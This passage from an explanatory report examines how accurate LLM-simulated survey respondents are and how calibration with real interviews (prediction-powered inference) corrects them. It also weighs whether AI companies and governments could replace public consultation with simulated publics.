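Suppose 0.4% of subscribers cancelled last time, the simulation predicts that 0.5% will cancel this time, and 0.6% do. The simulation is off by 0.1 percentage points and last time's rate is off by 0.2, so the simulation's skill is 0.5. If it had predicted 1.5%, its skill would be −3.5, and the company would have done better to assume that the rate would stay at 0.4%. Scoring the prediction for each subscriber separately would be a mistake, because a useless forecast that nobody will cancel would be right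 99.4% of the time.

Forecasts of yes-or-no events, such as a reversal, should give a probability. The usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A 70% forecast that the company will restore the model scores 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, which can be hard to beat. In a contest run by the Center for Open Science, ten teams estimated how likely 132 research findings were to hold up in new data, and none scored better than 0.25 in the first round.

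A single withdrawal provides only one outcome, which a poor forecaster could predict by luck. Several companies would have to register forecasts for many product changes, including those that draw no complaints. If they published only the forecasts for changes that caused an outcry, a model that always predicted an outcry would appear perfectly accurate.

How accurate the probabilities need to be depends on what the company would do with them. Suppose that keeping the old model available for another three months costs $1 million and would prevent a protest that would otherwise cost $20 million in cancellations and hurried repairs. Keeping the model is then worth the money if the chance of a protest is above 5%. A simulation that only rates a protest as "unlikely" doesn't help the company decide, because "unlikely" could mean 2% or 10%. Over 50 withdrawals, a 2% risk would lead to one protest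 on average and a 10% risk to five, so the company would need a record of about 50 withdrawals to begin telling the two apart.

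## How results depend on set-up, and how human data can correct them

Before registering a prediction about a chatbot, a forecaster has to choose a model, a prompt, the personas' traits and a randomness setting. Other reasonable choices could give a different answer. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) ran the same simulations in many different ways to measure how much the answers can differ.

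### Many reasonable set-ups, many answers

Cummins started with 85 people who had filled in two psychological questionnaires. One measured how much they believed that people generally get what they deserve, and the other compared their gut feelings towards Black and White Americans. Cummins then simulated the same people in 252 ways, using nine models and varying the randomness or reasoning effort, the number of traits in the prompt, and whether the model received the questions together or separately.

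Among the real people, scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. Depending on the set-up, a researcher could have concluded that the two attitudes go together, are unrelated or are opposed. Chance typically moves a correlation among 85 people by only about 0.1, so it can't explain a range this wide.

Small changes to the set-up could change the results a lot. The most accurate set-up used GPT-3.5 with a temperature of 1 and gave a correlation of 0.24. The correlation was −0.18 at a temperature of 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5. No set-up was best for all purposes. Those that ranked people more accurately on the first questionnaire tended to do slightly worse on the correlation between the two questionnaires.

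Cummins also re-examined part of "Out of One, Many", the paper that introduced the method. In that study, GPT-3 predicted each of a voter's traits and opinions from the others, and the resulting pattern of associations had a correlation of 0.72 with the pattern among real voters. Cummins repeated the task with 500 of the voters and 66 set-ups, of which 53 produced enough usable answers. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The set-up with the highest correlation had done worse than about three-quarters of the others at reproducing the link between the two questionnaires.

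This lets an interested party choose a set-up that gives the result it wants. Suppose 66 set-ups produce independent estimates of approval for the benefits office's chatbot, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 8 points. The highest estimate will be around 69% and the lowest around 31%. The chatbot's supplier could publish the first and a group campaigning against it the second, and both could describe their methods truthfully. A careful analyst can also select a result unintentionally, by trying a few prompts and keeping the one whose results look most plausible.

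Cummins recommends deciding in advance what the simulation is for and how to judge it, and publishing the results of all the reasonable set-ups. If the benefits office saw the other 65 estimates, it would read a supplier's claim of 69% very differently. Cummins also suggests choosing a set-up with one part of a human sample and testing it on another. This worked well with the 500 voters, where the chosen set-up scored 0.88 on the half used to select it and 0.80 on the other half. It failed with the 85 people, where the chosen set-up matched the correlation in the first half almost exactly but gave −0.02 in the second half, when the real figure was 0.36. Half of that sample is only about 40 people, which is too few to tell whether a set-up is good or just fits by chance.

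### Individuals or percentages

Some changes of set-up make less difference. Lam and colleagues questioned their simulated Singaporeans in two ways, giving them the questionnaire in small batches or all in one prompt. On average, the simulated answers were off by 0.40 standard deviations with the batches and 0.37 with the single prompt, and on 24 of 27 questions both methods erred in the same direction. The single prompt also reproduced the associations between opinions somewhat better. Answers to individual questions could still differ noticeably between the methods. On whether immigration gives asylum to political refugees, real people averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the simulated people averaged 1.76 with the batches and 1.30 with the single prompt.

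Both of these methods simulate individuals. Asking the model to predict the percentage of people who would choose each answer is a bigger change, and usually gives more accurate results. Gong and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,680 combinations of question and group. The predicted percentages were closer to the real distribution than the simulated individuals' answers in 77% of combinations, and gave a more accurate average answer in 73%. The error in the average was smaller by about a tenth of the scale.

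Direct prediction did worse mainly where a group was nearly unanimous, because the model predicted too much disagreement. The simulated individuals happened to be right in those cases because they tend to give identical answers anyway. The comparison also favours direct prediction because Gong and colleagues described each simulated member of a group in the same words, so differences in age, income or experience could not produce different answers. A simulation with varied personas might have done better.

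The errors of direct prediction were also easier to anticipate. Gong and colleagues trained a statistical program to predict the size of the error from the group and the wording of the question. It explained about half of the variation in the error on questions it had not seen. The same approach failed completely for simulated individuals. A pollster could use such a program to decide which questions to put to real people, though one trained on American political questions may not work for questions about a benefits chatbot.

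This study tested only GPT-4o-mini, but newer models show the same advantage. Chen and colleagues found that asking for the probability of each answer, instead of a single answer, more than halved the error in the overall distribution on their American questions. This agrees with Grief-Albert and colleagues' results for tuned models. An office that only wants to know the level of support should therefore ask the model for probabilities.

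### Training the model on survey answers

Researchers can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples, in this case real people's survey answers. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), several studies found that this brings the model's predicted distributions of answers closer to those of human groups.

The improvement may not carry over to new topics. *Probable but Not Valid* describes a model that Kim and Lee fine-tuned on the General Social Survey. The model predicted people's missing answers well, but did less well on questions that had never been in the survey. Chen and colleagues likewise note that models fine-tuned to match the answers of people in different countries still generalise poorly.

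A good test therefore separates data the model was trained on from data it wasn't. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) does this with the World Values Survey, setting aside 2,719 entries for new questions, 1,179 for new populations and 471 for both. Huang and Li (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, fine-tuned one model on the distribution of answers to each question and another on how a person's answers relate to one another. They report that combining the two generalises better to new questions and populations than other methods. That is encouraging, but a method can outperform others and still be wrong by ten points about reactions to a chatbot. The office would need some human answers about the chatbot to measure that error.

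### Why a good match elsewhere isn't enough

Vendors and researchers often defend a simulation by showing that it reproduced an earlier survey or experiment. Hullman and colleagues call this approach "validate-then-simulate" and argue that it can't justify replacing people in a new study. They draw on work by Jens Ludwig and colleagues, who set out two conditions under which a researcher could safely treat simulated answers as human ones.

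One condition is that the model's training data contain none of the questions or scenarios the researcher wants to generalise about, which rules out memorisation. Outsiders can rarely check this, because the companies behind the most capable models usually don't publish their training data.

The other condition is that the model's errors don't distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Errors that are small or cancel out can still distort it. The simulation in the earlier example got the county's total exactly right but missed the gap between claimants and non-claimants. Hullman and colleagues cite a similar result by Naoki Egami and colleagues, who used predicted labels in a regression. The labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

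To check the second condition, researchers need human answers to the new question. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who already knew the condition held would not need the simulation.

Past successes can also be less informative than they look. When Ziyan Cui and colleagues used language models to replicate 156 experiments, the models reproduced up to 81% of the original main effects. But they also produced statistically significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the original studies had found none. Journals mostly publish studies that find effects, so a model that nearly always predicts an effect will reproduce most published findings.

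Hullman and colleagues accept that simulations can help with exploratory work, such as choosing which of many designs to test on people. For conclusions about a population, they recommend statistical calibration, which uses human answers to measure the model's errors and correct the estimate. With calibration, the model doesn't need to have predicted people's answers well in other studies. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), a blog post, makes the same argument and adds that a small number of cases with both human and simulated answers can be enough for calibration.

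### The simplest correction

Suppose the benefits office simulates all 100,000 adults in the county, and 69% of them approve of the chatbot. It then interviews 500 randomly chosen adults, of whom 60% approve. Among the simulated versions of those same 500 people, 71% approve. The simulation is therefore 11 points too high for the people the office can check, and the office subtracts 11 points from the county figure:

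$$69 + (60 - 71) = 58$$

In general, let Y be a person's real answer and f the simulated answer for the same person. With N simulated people and a calibration sample of n real ones, the calibrated estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the simulated average, and the second is the average gap between human and simulated answers. If both sets of people represent the county, the expected value is E[f] + E[Y] − E[f], which is E[Y], the true average. The model's bias cancels out however large it is. For example, adding 20 points to every simulated answer would raise the first term by 20 and lower the second by 20.

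Approval was 60% in the interviews alone, so the simulation lowered the estimate by 2 points, because the model predicted slightly more approval among the 500 interviewees (71%) than in the county (69%). This suggests that the sample happened to include too many people of the kinds who like the chatbot. The correction removes some of this sampling error if the model is right about which kinds those are, but adds noise if it's wrong.

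Researchers now call this method prediction-powered inference (PPI). *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposed it for language models in social science, with human answers as the gold standard and simulated ones as extra information that may or may not help. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. They used it with predictions from census data, and it works the same way with predictions from a language model.

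### Giving the simulation the right weight

The simple correction can make an estimate less precise than one based on the human answers alone. With an unlimited number of simulated people, the only uncertainty is in the average gap between human and simulated answers. Its variance is Var(Y − f)/n, where Y is a person's answer, f is the simulated answer for that person, and n is the number of people surveyed. If simulated answers vary a lot but only loosely follow the human ones, the gaps vary more than the human answers do.

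The solution is to multiply the adjustment by a weight, λ:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(F - \bar f)$$

Here Ȳ is the average human answer in the sample, f̄ is the average simulated answer for the same people, and F is the simulated average for the whole county. A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. Write r for the correlation between real and simulated answers, and σ_Y and σ_f for their standard deviations. The variance is then

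$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_\lambda) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda r\sigma_Y\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n}$$

This is smallest when λ = rσ_Y/σ_f, which is the correlation divided by the spread ratio. Putting that weight into the formula gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_\lambda) = (1 - r^2)\,\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}$$

The last fraction is the variance of the human sample alone. The simulation can therefore help only if r differs from zero. In a large sample, the weighted version is never less precise than the interviews alone.

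The European survey of workers shows why the weight matters. On concrete uses of AI, answers from both Claude and GPT-4.1 mini correlated at roughly 0.36 with the real ones. Claude's spread ratio was only 0.38, so its best weight is 0.95, and the simple correction, which uses a weight of 1, is close to the best possible. GPT's spread ratio was a more realistic 0.81, so its best weight is 0.44. Using a weight of 1 with GPT's answers would reduce the precision of 500 interviews to that of about 466. With the best weights, both models would add the same amount of information. Claude's answers vary too little, which makes its simulated public misleading on its own, but this does no harm here because the interviews supply the missing variety.

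### What 500 interviews are worth

Dividing the number of interviews by 1 − r² gives the effective sample size, the number of ordinary interviews that would be equally precise. For r = 0.36:

$$\frac{500}{1 - 0.36^2} = \frac{500}{0.870} \approx 575$$

The table shows other values. The last column is the usual 95% margin of error when 58% of people approve.

| Correlation between people's real and simulated answers | 500 interviews are worth about | Margin of error (percentage points) |
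|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | ±4.3 |
| 0.16 | 513 | ±4.3 |
| 0.36 | 575 | ±4.0 |
| 0.50 | 667 | ±3.7 |
| 0.85 | 1,800 | ±2.3 |

The formula needs the correlation across individuals answering the same question, and a value of 0.85 would be very valuable. GPT-4's predictions in the archive of 70 survey experiments also had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, but it would be a serious mistake to use the 0.85 row for them, because that figure describes how well the model distinguished large treatment effects from small ones.

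A high correlation across experiments doesn't show that a model can predict how individuals differ. If a model predicted the average result of every experiment perfectly but gave everyone in an experiment the same answer, its correlation across experiments would be 1. But its answers would contain no information about which of the office's 500 interviewees approve of the chatbot, so adding them to the interviews would make the office's estimate no more precise. The same is true of correlations across survey questions, countries or products.

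Even 0.36 may be optimistic for the chatbot. The European figure is for an average of eight questions, which is easier to predict than the answer to one. The gains that researchers have measured are mostly small:

- **Moral dilemmas.** Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones. As Hullman and colleagues report, the combination was worth at most 11,275 human decisions, which implies a correlation of about 0.35.
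- **Two large social surveys.** Hullman and colleagues also cite a study by Stefan Krsteski and colleagues, in which calibration with 100 human answers increased the effective sample size by up to 14%.
- **Opinions and health.** Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested 37 opinion questions and 46 health questions from American surveys. The best language models increased the effective sample size by less than 3% on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16.

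Wei and Zhu also trained conventional statistical programs on earlier rounds of the same surveys. These did better than the language models, with average gains of 7.5% for opinions and 12.2% for health, though the gains varied widely between questions. Computer use was among the most predictable items in the opinion survey, with a gain of more than 20%, while demographic traits were weak predictors of many political and social attitudes.

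A language model could be most useful for a new product, which has no earlier rounds to learn from. When Wei and Zhu used GPT-5-mini to predict how people rate their own health, its answers had a correlation of 0.44 with the real ones. A statistical program reached 0.33 after training on 100 people's answers and 0.46 after training on 1,000, so the model did about as well as a program trained on several hundred interviews. But the office will have 500 interviews anyway and could train such a program on them, so the language model's advantage may be small.

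Whether a gain of 75 interviews is worthwhile depends on what an interview costs. Verasight's online panel charges about $4.50 per interview, so 75 more would cost about $340, probably less than the staff time needed to build and check a simulation. If the office had to visit claimants at home for $60 each, the saving would be $4,500. Generating more simulated people won't increase the gain much, since with 10,000 of them, 500 interviews are already worth about 570.

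### What the correction assumes

The most important assumption is that the calibration sample represents the people the office wants to know about. Suppose the office recruits its 500 interviewees online, and 15% of the county's adults don't use the internet. The simulation predicts 70% approval in both groups, but actual approval is 62% among internet users and 30% among the others, or 57% overall. The office finds that the simulation is 8 points too high among its interviewees and corrects the estimate to 62%. That is still about 5 points too high, and the office can't detect the error from its data. Interviewing more internet users would narrow the margin of error around the estimate without correcting it.

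Survey weights can help if the office knows how its sample differs from the county and has interviewed at least some people from each group. Wei and Zhu stress that calibration doesn't by itself correct for people who refuse to take part or can't be reached. This is a serious problem for an AI product, because people who avoid online surveys may also be the most likely to struggle with a chatbot.

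The calibration sample must also have answered the question being simulated. GPT's bias in the European survey was −0.02 on general views of AI and −0.27 on concrete uses. An employer who used the first figure to correct the second would have left nearly all of the error in place. Likewise, interviews about the office's website can't calibrate a simulation about its chatbot, and interviews from before a data leak can't calibrate one about opinion afterwards. The office has to describe the actual chatbot to real people and ask what they think. Because calibration depends on these answers, it can make a survey more precise but can't forecast opinion before anyone has been surveyed.

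The simulation must also use traits that the office knows for both its interviewees and the wider population, and both sources must record them in the same way. A detailed interview might improve the simulated answers of 500 people, but the office has no such interviews for the other 99,500 adults. Wei and Zhu could use only traits that the census survey also recorded, such as age, education, occupation and income, which may be one reason their gains were small.

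Researchers also can't correct a simulation with the same answers they used to train the model or choose the prompt. If the office tries 66 prompts on its 500 interviewees and keeps the best, the simulation will look more accurate than it is. Setting aside 100 interviews for choosing the prompt would avoid this, but at a correlation of 0.36 the other 400 would be only as precise as about 460 without the simulation, fewer than the original 500. Cross-fitting wastes fewer interviews, because the office divides the sample into parts and predicts each part's answers with a set-up chosen on the others.

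Small groups need their own interviews. A random sample of 500 adults would include only about ten of the 2,000 claimants with impaired vision, too few to estimate a separate correction reliably. If the office applied the county's average correction instead, it would miss any error specific to that group.

The same issue arises in experiments. Suppose a promise of human review really raises approval by 8 points, but the simulation overstates approval by 14 points among people who have read the promise and by 8 points among people who haven't. If the office pools everyone and subtracts the average error of 11 points from both groups, the corrections cancel when it compares them, and it estimates the effect of the promise at 14 points. Mozer shows that this bias stays the same however many people the office interviews. The office can correct it by measuring the error separately in each group.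 Van Loon and Kanopka, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, recommend using simulated answers in this supporting role within randomised experiments. They describe their software for the calculations in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026).

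## Using simulations in place of consulting people

A benefits office has to interview some real people to calibrate its simulated public, but those people can only answer the questions the office has chosen. Consultation also lets affected people raise other issues and influence the decision. If a simulated public gives answers similar to real people's for a few hundred dollars, an AI company or a government may be tempted to skip consultation.

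### How AI companies have asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the paper on this exercise, argues that language models tend to reflect the values of a limited part of society, and that developers had no well-defined way to bring the public's views into training. According to the news site Democracy Technologies, the organisers accepted only people who already knew something about AI, to avoid off-topic proposals. This was practical but excluded the people most like the claimants who would struggle with a chatbot.

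Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) report in *Democratic AI is Possible* that Anthropic removed duplicates from the proposals, changed the wording slightly and used the result to train a research model. It later used one clause in training a model that it released, they write. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a legal essay, quotes the company's summary of it as "a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior". Although members of the public can inform such a document, it describes the company's intentions.

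OpenAI funded outside experiments through a grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, and later ran its own. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible chatbot responses to at least five prompts where people disagree about the right answer, and explained their rankings. A language model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training instead of from the rules.

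Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of them into changes to the Model Spec, deferred others and rejected the rest. It used a reasoning model to look for patterns in the disagreements and propose new rules, while a researcher did the same by reading the responses. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. OpenAI acknowledges that it never asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

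Other companies have run similar exercises, including Meta's Community Forums and Google DeepMind's STELA project. In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had samples of Americans and Indians discuss how AI agents should behave, after they had a chance to study the subject and question experts. The largest effort is Global Dialogues. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports six rounds that year, with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. It lists Meta, the AI company Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes among the users of the results, but gives no example of a product release that the results changed.

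Ovadya and colleagues rank such exercises by how much power the company gives up:

- **Level 0:** the company decides alone.
- **Level 1:** the public's views inform the decision, but the company chooses the question and interprets the answers.
- **Level 2:** the public's proposal takes effect unless the company vetoes it by a procedure set in advance.
- **Level 3:** the result is binding.
- **Levels 4 and 5:** the company also gives up control over when a process starts and, at level 5, over how it works.

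They place Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums at level 1, and OpenAI's exercise fits there too.

There is no public evidence that any AI developer has replaced consultation with a simulated public, or used one to decide whether to release a model. Some may have done so privately, since companies rarely publish their market research. From what is known, though, the risk that AI companies will replace consultation lies in the future.

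### Where simulated publics are already in use

Companies in other industries are buying simulations from sellers such as the start-up Simile. Joon Sung Park, who leads Simile, also led the study that built digital twins from two-hour interviews. According to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, the pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's simulated people to look for ways to get patients to take their medicine. Other clients include the consulting firm Deloitte and the financial app Wealthfront. In July 2026, investors valued Simile at $2 billion.

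Simile says its answers are 85% to 99% accurate, depending on the scenario and the population. The meaning of such a figure depends on how accuracy is measured. In Park's study, giving everyone the most common answer scored 75% when measured relative to people's consistency. Simile charges more for larger panels, although Verasight found that increasing a simulation from 500 people to 5,000 barely reduced its error. Marlar and Ritter announced in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that Gallup, a polling company that helps supply Simile's data, is testing the simulated answers. Gallup calls this validation independent, but it is also Simile's partner, so the results will be more convincing if it publishes the failures as well as the successes.

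In March 2026, Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026), an article about maternal health, reported "new findings" that most people trust their own doctors and nurses. The findings came from people simulated with AI by the company Aaru. Axios didn't explain this in the first version but later added it, along with an editor's note.

Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), which an American policy organisation commissioned, used respondents simulated by Aaru. Its main pages describe what "Americans" think and what "respondents" have experienced. It reports that nearly 60% of respondents said they or someone close to them had had complications in pregnancy or childbirth, but simulated respondents have no such experiences. The poll explains its method only at the end, where it also claims that Aaru's data are "exceptionally accurate" and that Aaru's approach avoids bias. The simulation put trust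 in physicians at 52.6% and in nurses at 52.1%. Verasight's strongest simulation was off by 6.6 points on average, and with an error of that size the true figure for either could be below 50%.

*A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients begs them to question* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Aaru co-founder Ned Koh as telling clients, "Do not trust us. Do not trust our model." The Axios article did not include a similar warning for its readers.

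Weatherby and Recht, in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, complained that the findings "were made up". This goes a little far if Aaru did build its simulated people from real demographic and behavioural data, as Heartland Forward says. But a reader who sees the word "poll" will assume that someone asked people a question. 50+1 (2026), a website that averages American polls, announced soon afterwards that it would exclude simulated ones for this reason, and also for a statistical one. Averaging polls reduces error only if the polls make different mistakes, while simulations often rely on the same models and data. With n estimates instead of two, the earlier formula for the typical error of an average becomes

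$$e\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

The average of ten simulated polls, each with a typical error of 6 points, is off by about 1.9 points if the errors are independent, but by 5.4 points if they have a correlation of 0.8. Agreement among the polls could therefore give false confidence.

Published simulations may also influence the opinions they are meant to describe. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a political communication scholar interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), worried that leaders would learn from AI what the public thinks and then repeat it to the public. People who hear that nearly everyone accepts a new technology may become more willing to accept it.

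There is less evidence that governments use simulations. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) cites a report in *The Spectator* that Morgan McSweeney, then chief of staff in Downing Street, was experimenting with simulated voters. A former Downing Street adviser founded Electric Twin, a company that sells simulated audiences. But Jon Nash, whose company Prime Radiant is building such tools for a mayoral campaign, told Key that people who work on policy have "very little appetite for anything synthetic" because it lacks credibility. According to eWEEK, governments are increasingly turning to simulations, for example to predict how rural voters will react to climate laws, but it names no agency that does so. None of these accounts describes a government cancelling a consultation because it had a simulation.

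### The case for simulating

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 16 papers and products that proposed replacing human participants in research or technology development with AI. Fourteen of the proposals mentioned speed or scale, eight mentioned lower costs, eight mentioned including more kinds of people, and six mentioned protecting participants from harm. (William Agnew, the lead author, is not the Agnew who directs research at the Collective Intelligence Project.)

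Testing on simulations could also spare real people from harm. In *Simulating Humans at Scale*, a podcast from the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, Park points out that companies now test most social designs by releasing them. If a new feed spreads negative emotions, real users suffer before the company finds out. Similarly, a company deciding how its chatbot should respond to someone who is suicidal can't ethically try out bad responses on people at risk. A simulation might reveal some of the worst responses, but it might also make a harmful one look safe. Because of this risk and the weak evidence that simulations predict behaviour, the company would still need clinicians to review the responses.

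Simulation is also useful for screening. Park says that CVS can put only a limited number of questions to real customers. Suppose the benefits office has 20 draft announcements for its chatbot. Testing each on 500 people at $4.50 per interview would cost $45,000. If the office simulated all 20 and tested only the best three on people, the interviews would cost $6,750. If the real effects and the predictions both follow bell curves, picking the announcement with the best prediction has an expected advantage over a random choice of

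$$r \times \sigma \times m$$

where r is the correlation between predicted and real effects, σ is the standard deviation of the real effects, and m is the expected maximum of 20 random draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.87. With a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 3 points, the advantage is 2.8 points of approval, even before the office tests anything on people.

Simulations are also attractive because they can be kept confidential. Key describes how British governments seem to leak budget measures to see how the public will react, and then appear to make embarrassing U-turns on policies they never announced. A minister could test the same measures on a simulated public without anyone hearing of them, and an AI company could do the same with an unreleased product. But secrecy can also protect a bad decision. If the benefits office consults claimants and goes ahead even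 though most of them object, it has to explain why, whereas it can ignore the same objections in a private simulation without anyone else knowing.

Supporters also argue that without a simulation, often nobody would be asked. This is true of many small decisions. No council will hold a public meeting about the wording of each page on its website, but a simulation might find a confusing sentence. James He, co-founder of the simulation company Artificial Societies, told Key that policymakers should consult simulations as well as the people their policies affect. The danger is that they will consult only the simulations, which are cheaper. eWEEK warns of "drift", in which an agency under pressure to save money comes to rely on simulated consultation because it is convenient.

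AI has also made it cheaper to ask real people. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI allows structured discussion among tens of thousands of people instead of dozens, partly by summarising what they say. The pollster Fintan Smith told Key that AI interviewers can triple the richness of written answers, although some respondents refuse to talk to a chatbot. At Verasight's rate, a simple survey of 200 people costs about $900. Its margin of error would be about 7 points, which is small enough to tell a plan with 60% support from one with 40%. The benefits office should be able to show that it can't afford a survey like this before it says that it can't afford to ask anyone.

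### Objections that better models could answer

Agnew and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google or Google DeepMind, accept that there are reasonable motives for simulating participants but reject replacing people with simulations. They distinguish practical obstacles, which technical progress might overcome, from ways that simulation conflicts with the purpose of involving people.

Researchers describe four practical obstacles to using simulations in place of people. Models invent false information. They reflect the attitudes of the period when they were trained, so a model trained before 2018 would not predict how social media users' privacy concerns shifted after March 2018. They represent some groups poorly, including older, religious and widowed people. Finally, text can't easily replace measurements such as reaction times and facial expressions.

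Better models and data have already weakened some of these objections. Twins built from interviews are more accurate than personas, and a prompt can include recent news. But further progress isn't guaranteed. Park says in the podcast that current ways of building models have "sort of plateaued" at simulating people, because developers aim for rational machines and people are often irrational. Simile is training its own models for this reason, so he has a commercial interest in the claim, but the finding that digital twins are too rational supports it.

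Even if a simulation became accurate enough, its users would have to keep asking people to check that it was still accurate, because a later event such as a data leak could make it wrong in ways that old interviews wouldn't show. Accuracy can therefore justify consulting fewer people, but not going years without consulting anyone.

Agnew and colleagues raise another objection, which they think better models can't overcome. Researchers understand participants partly by imagining themselves in the same position, and they have little basis for doing this with a language model. If an alien pressed a button that means "I prefer the first design", a researcher couldn't conclude that it had a preference. This is a good reason not to treat a simulated claimant's explanation as an account of anyone's experience. It is a less convincing objection to forecasting. Weather forecasts don't depend on this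 kind of understanding, and they are useful because people can check them against the weather.

### What accuracy can't provide

If a simulation correctly predicted every claimant's answer to every question, the office would not need opinion surveys, but it might still have a reason to consult claimants. Agnew and colleagues take their idea of participation from Sherry Arnstein, whose 1969 essay on town planning described it as a redistribution of power to people excluded from political and economic processes. On this view, claimants should be able to put issues on the agenda, refuse to cooperate and hold the office to account.

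Whether simulated people raise issues depends partly on how accurate the simulation is. If the office asked an open question, a perfectly simulated claimant with impaired vision would mention that the chatbot doesn't work with her screen reader. Screening 20 announcements would not reveal this, because none of them mentions the problem. But even with open questions, the office decides when to run the simulation, what to ask and whether anyone reads the answers. A real claimant can bring up her screen reader without being asked, even at a meeting about opening hours.

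The right to refuse depends even less on how accurate a simulation is. Agnew and colleagues point out that people who take part in developing a technology can withhold their data, opt out, express discontent and resist. If 30% of claimants refuse to test the chatbot, the office has to solve that problem, whereas a correct prediction that 30% would refuse gives it the same information without the pressure to act. A digital twin can also keep answering questions after the person it represents has lost interest in the project or come to oppose it.

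Accountability requires someone outside the office who knows what happened. A claimant who warned about the screen reader can check whether the office fixed it, and can complain to a journalist or a regulator if it didn't. As Agnew and colleagues note, a language model that stands in for her will not report an unethical project. Participants in the Global Dialogues strongly preferred to have explanations and a means of recourse when AI makes decisions.

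Elections are the clearest case where a simulation can't replace consulting people. Even if a forecaster could predict every vote perfectly, the country would still have to hold the election, because a prediction gives nobody the authority to govern. But people don't expect a vote on most product decisions, such as the colour of a toothpaste tube, so simulating their preferences takes nothing away from them.

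Ovadya and colleagues suggest that the moral case for sharing power is stronger when a decision affects third parties, when those people can't easily avoid the effects, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. A benefits claimant, for example, can't switch to another office the way a shopper can switch shampoos. They also mention decisions to change the behaviour of models that many people depend on, emotionally or economically. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o was such a decision. An accurate forecast might have warned the company of the protest, but it would not have given users a say in the decision.

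Some people may prefer not to be consulted, because it takes time. A claimant with two jobs, for example, may be glad if the office can predict her views instead. Agnew and colleagues accept that communities may want to give up their role, but argue that someone has to ask them first. A simulation can't be used to find out whether they want to, because using it would assume they had already agreed.

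### When real consultation changes little

One reply is that real consultation often gives people no power either. At level 1, a company can consult 1,000 people and still do what it had already planned. The companies' own exercises support this reply. Anthropic used one clause from the public in a released model. OpenAI chose the prompts in advance, and says it is less likely to change a rule the higher that rule ranks in its hierarchy.

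*Guidance for Inclusive AI*, from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, warns that large survey platforms can make this worse. An organisation can choose the topic and wording to produce "evidence" of broad agreement with its plans, which the coalition calls "participant-washing". If the benefits office asks claimants only whether the chatbot should be blue or green, it learns little and they gain no influence. A careful simulation that reveals a serious problem might help claimants more.

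When the only goal is to gather information, a simulation can sometimes replace asking people. An ordinary opinion poll isn't a full consultation either, since respondents can't change the questions or follow up on the decision. Replacing a poll with a simulation mainly reduces accuracy, while replacing a real consultation also takes away people's standing in the decision. Critics of simulation sometimes treat these losses as the same.

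The reply is much weaker as a defence of substitution. Even a consultation with little influence leaves a record and people who can describe what happened. OpenAI published its participants' responses, so outsiders can compare what people asked for with what the company did. Consultation can also gain power over time. Ovadya and colleagues point out that Anthropic could have moved its exercise up to level 2 by deciding in advance how it would accept or reject the public's principles, and to level 3 by committing to adopt them. It makes no sense to bind an organisation to a simulation in the same way. If the benefits office promised to obey its simulated claimants, power would lie with whoever chose the model and wrote the prompts, because those choices could determine the result.

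If claimants have no influence now, a simulation that forecasts their objections more accurately would not give them any. The remedy is to let them propose questions and to require the office to give a public reason for each proposal it rejects.

### Rules for using simulated publics

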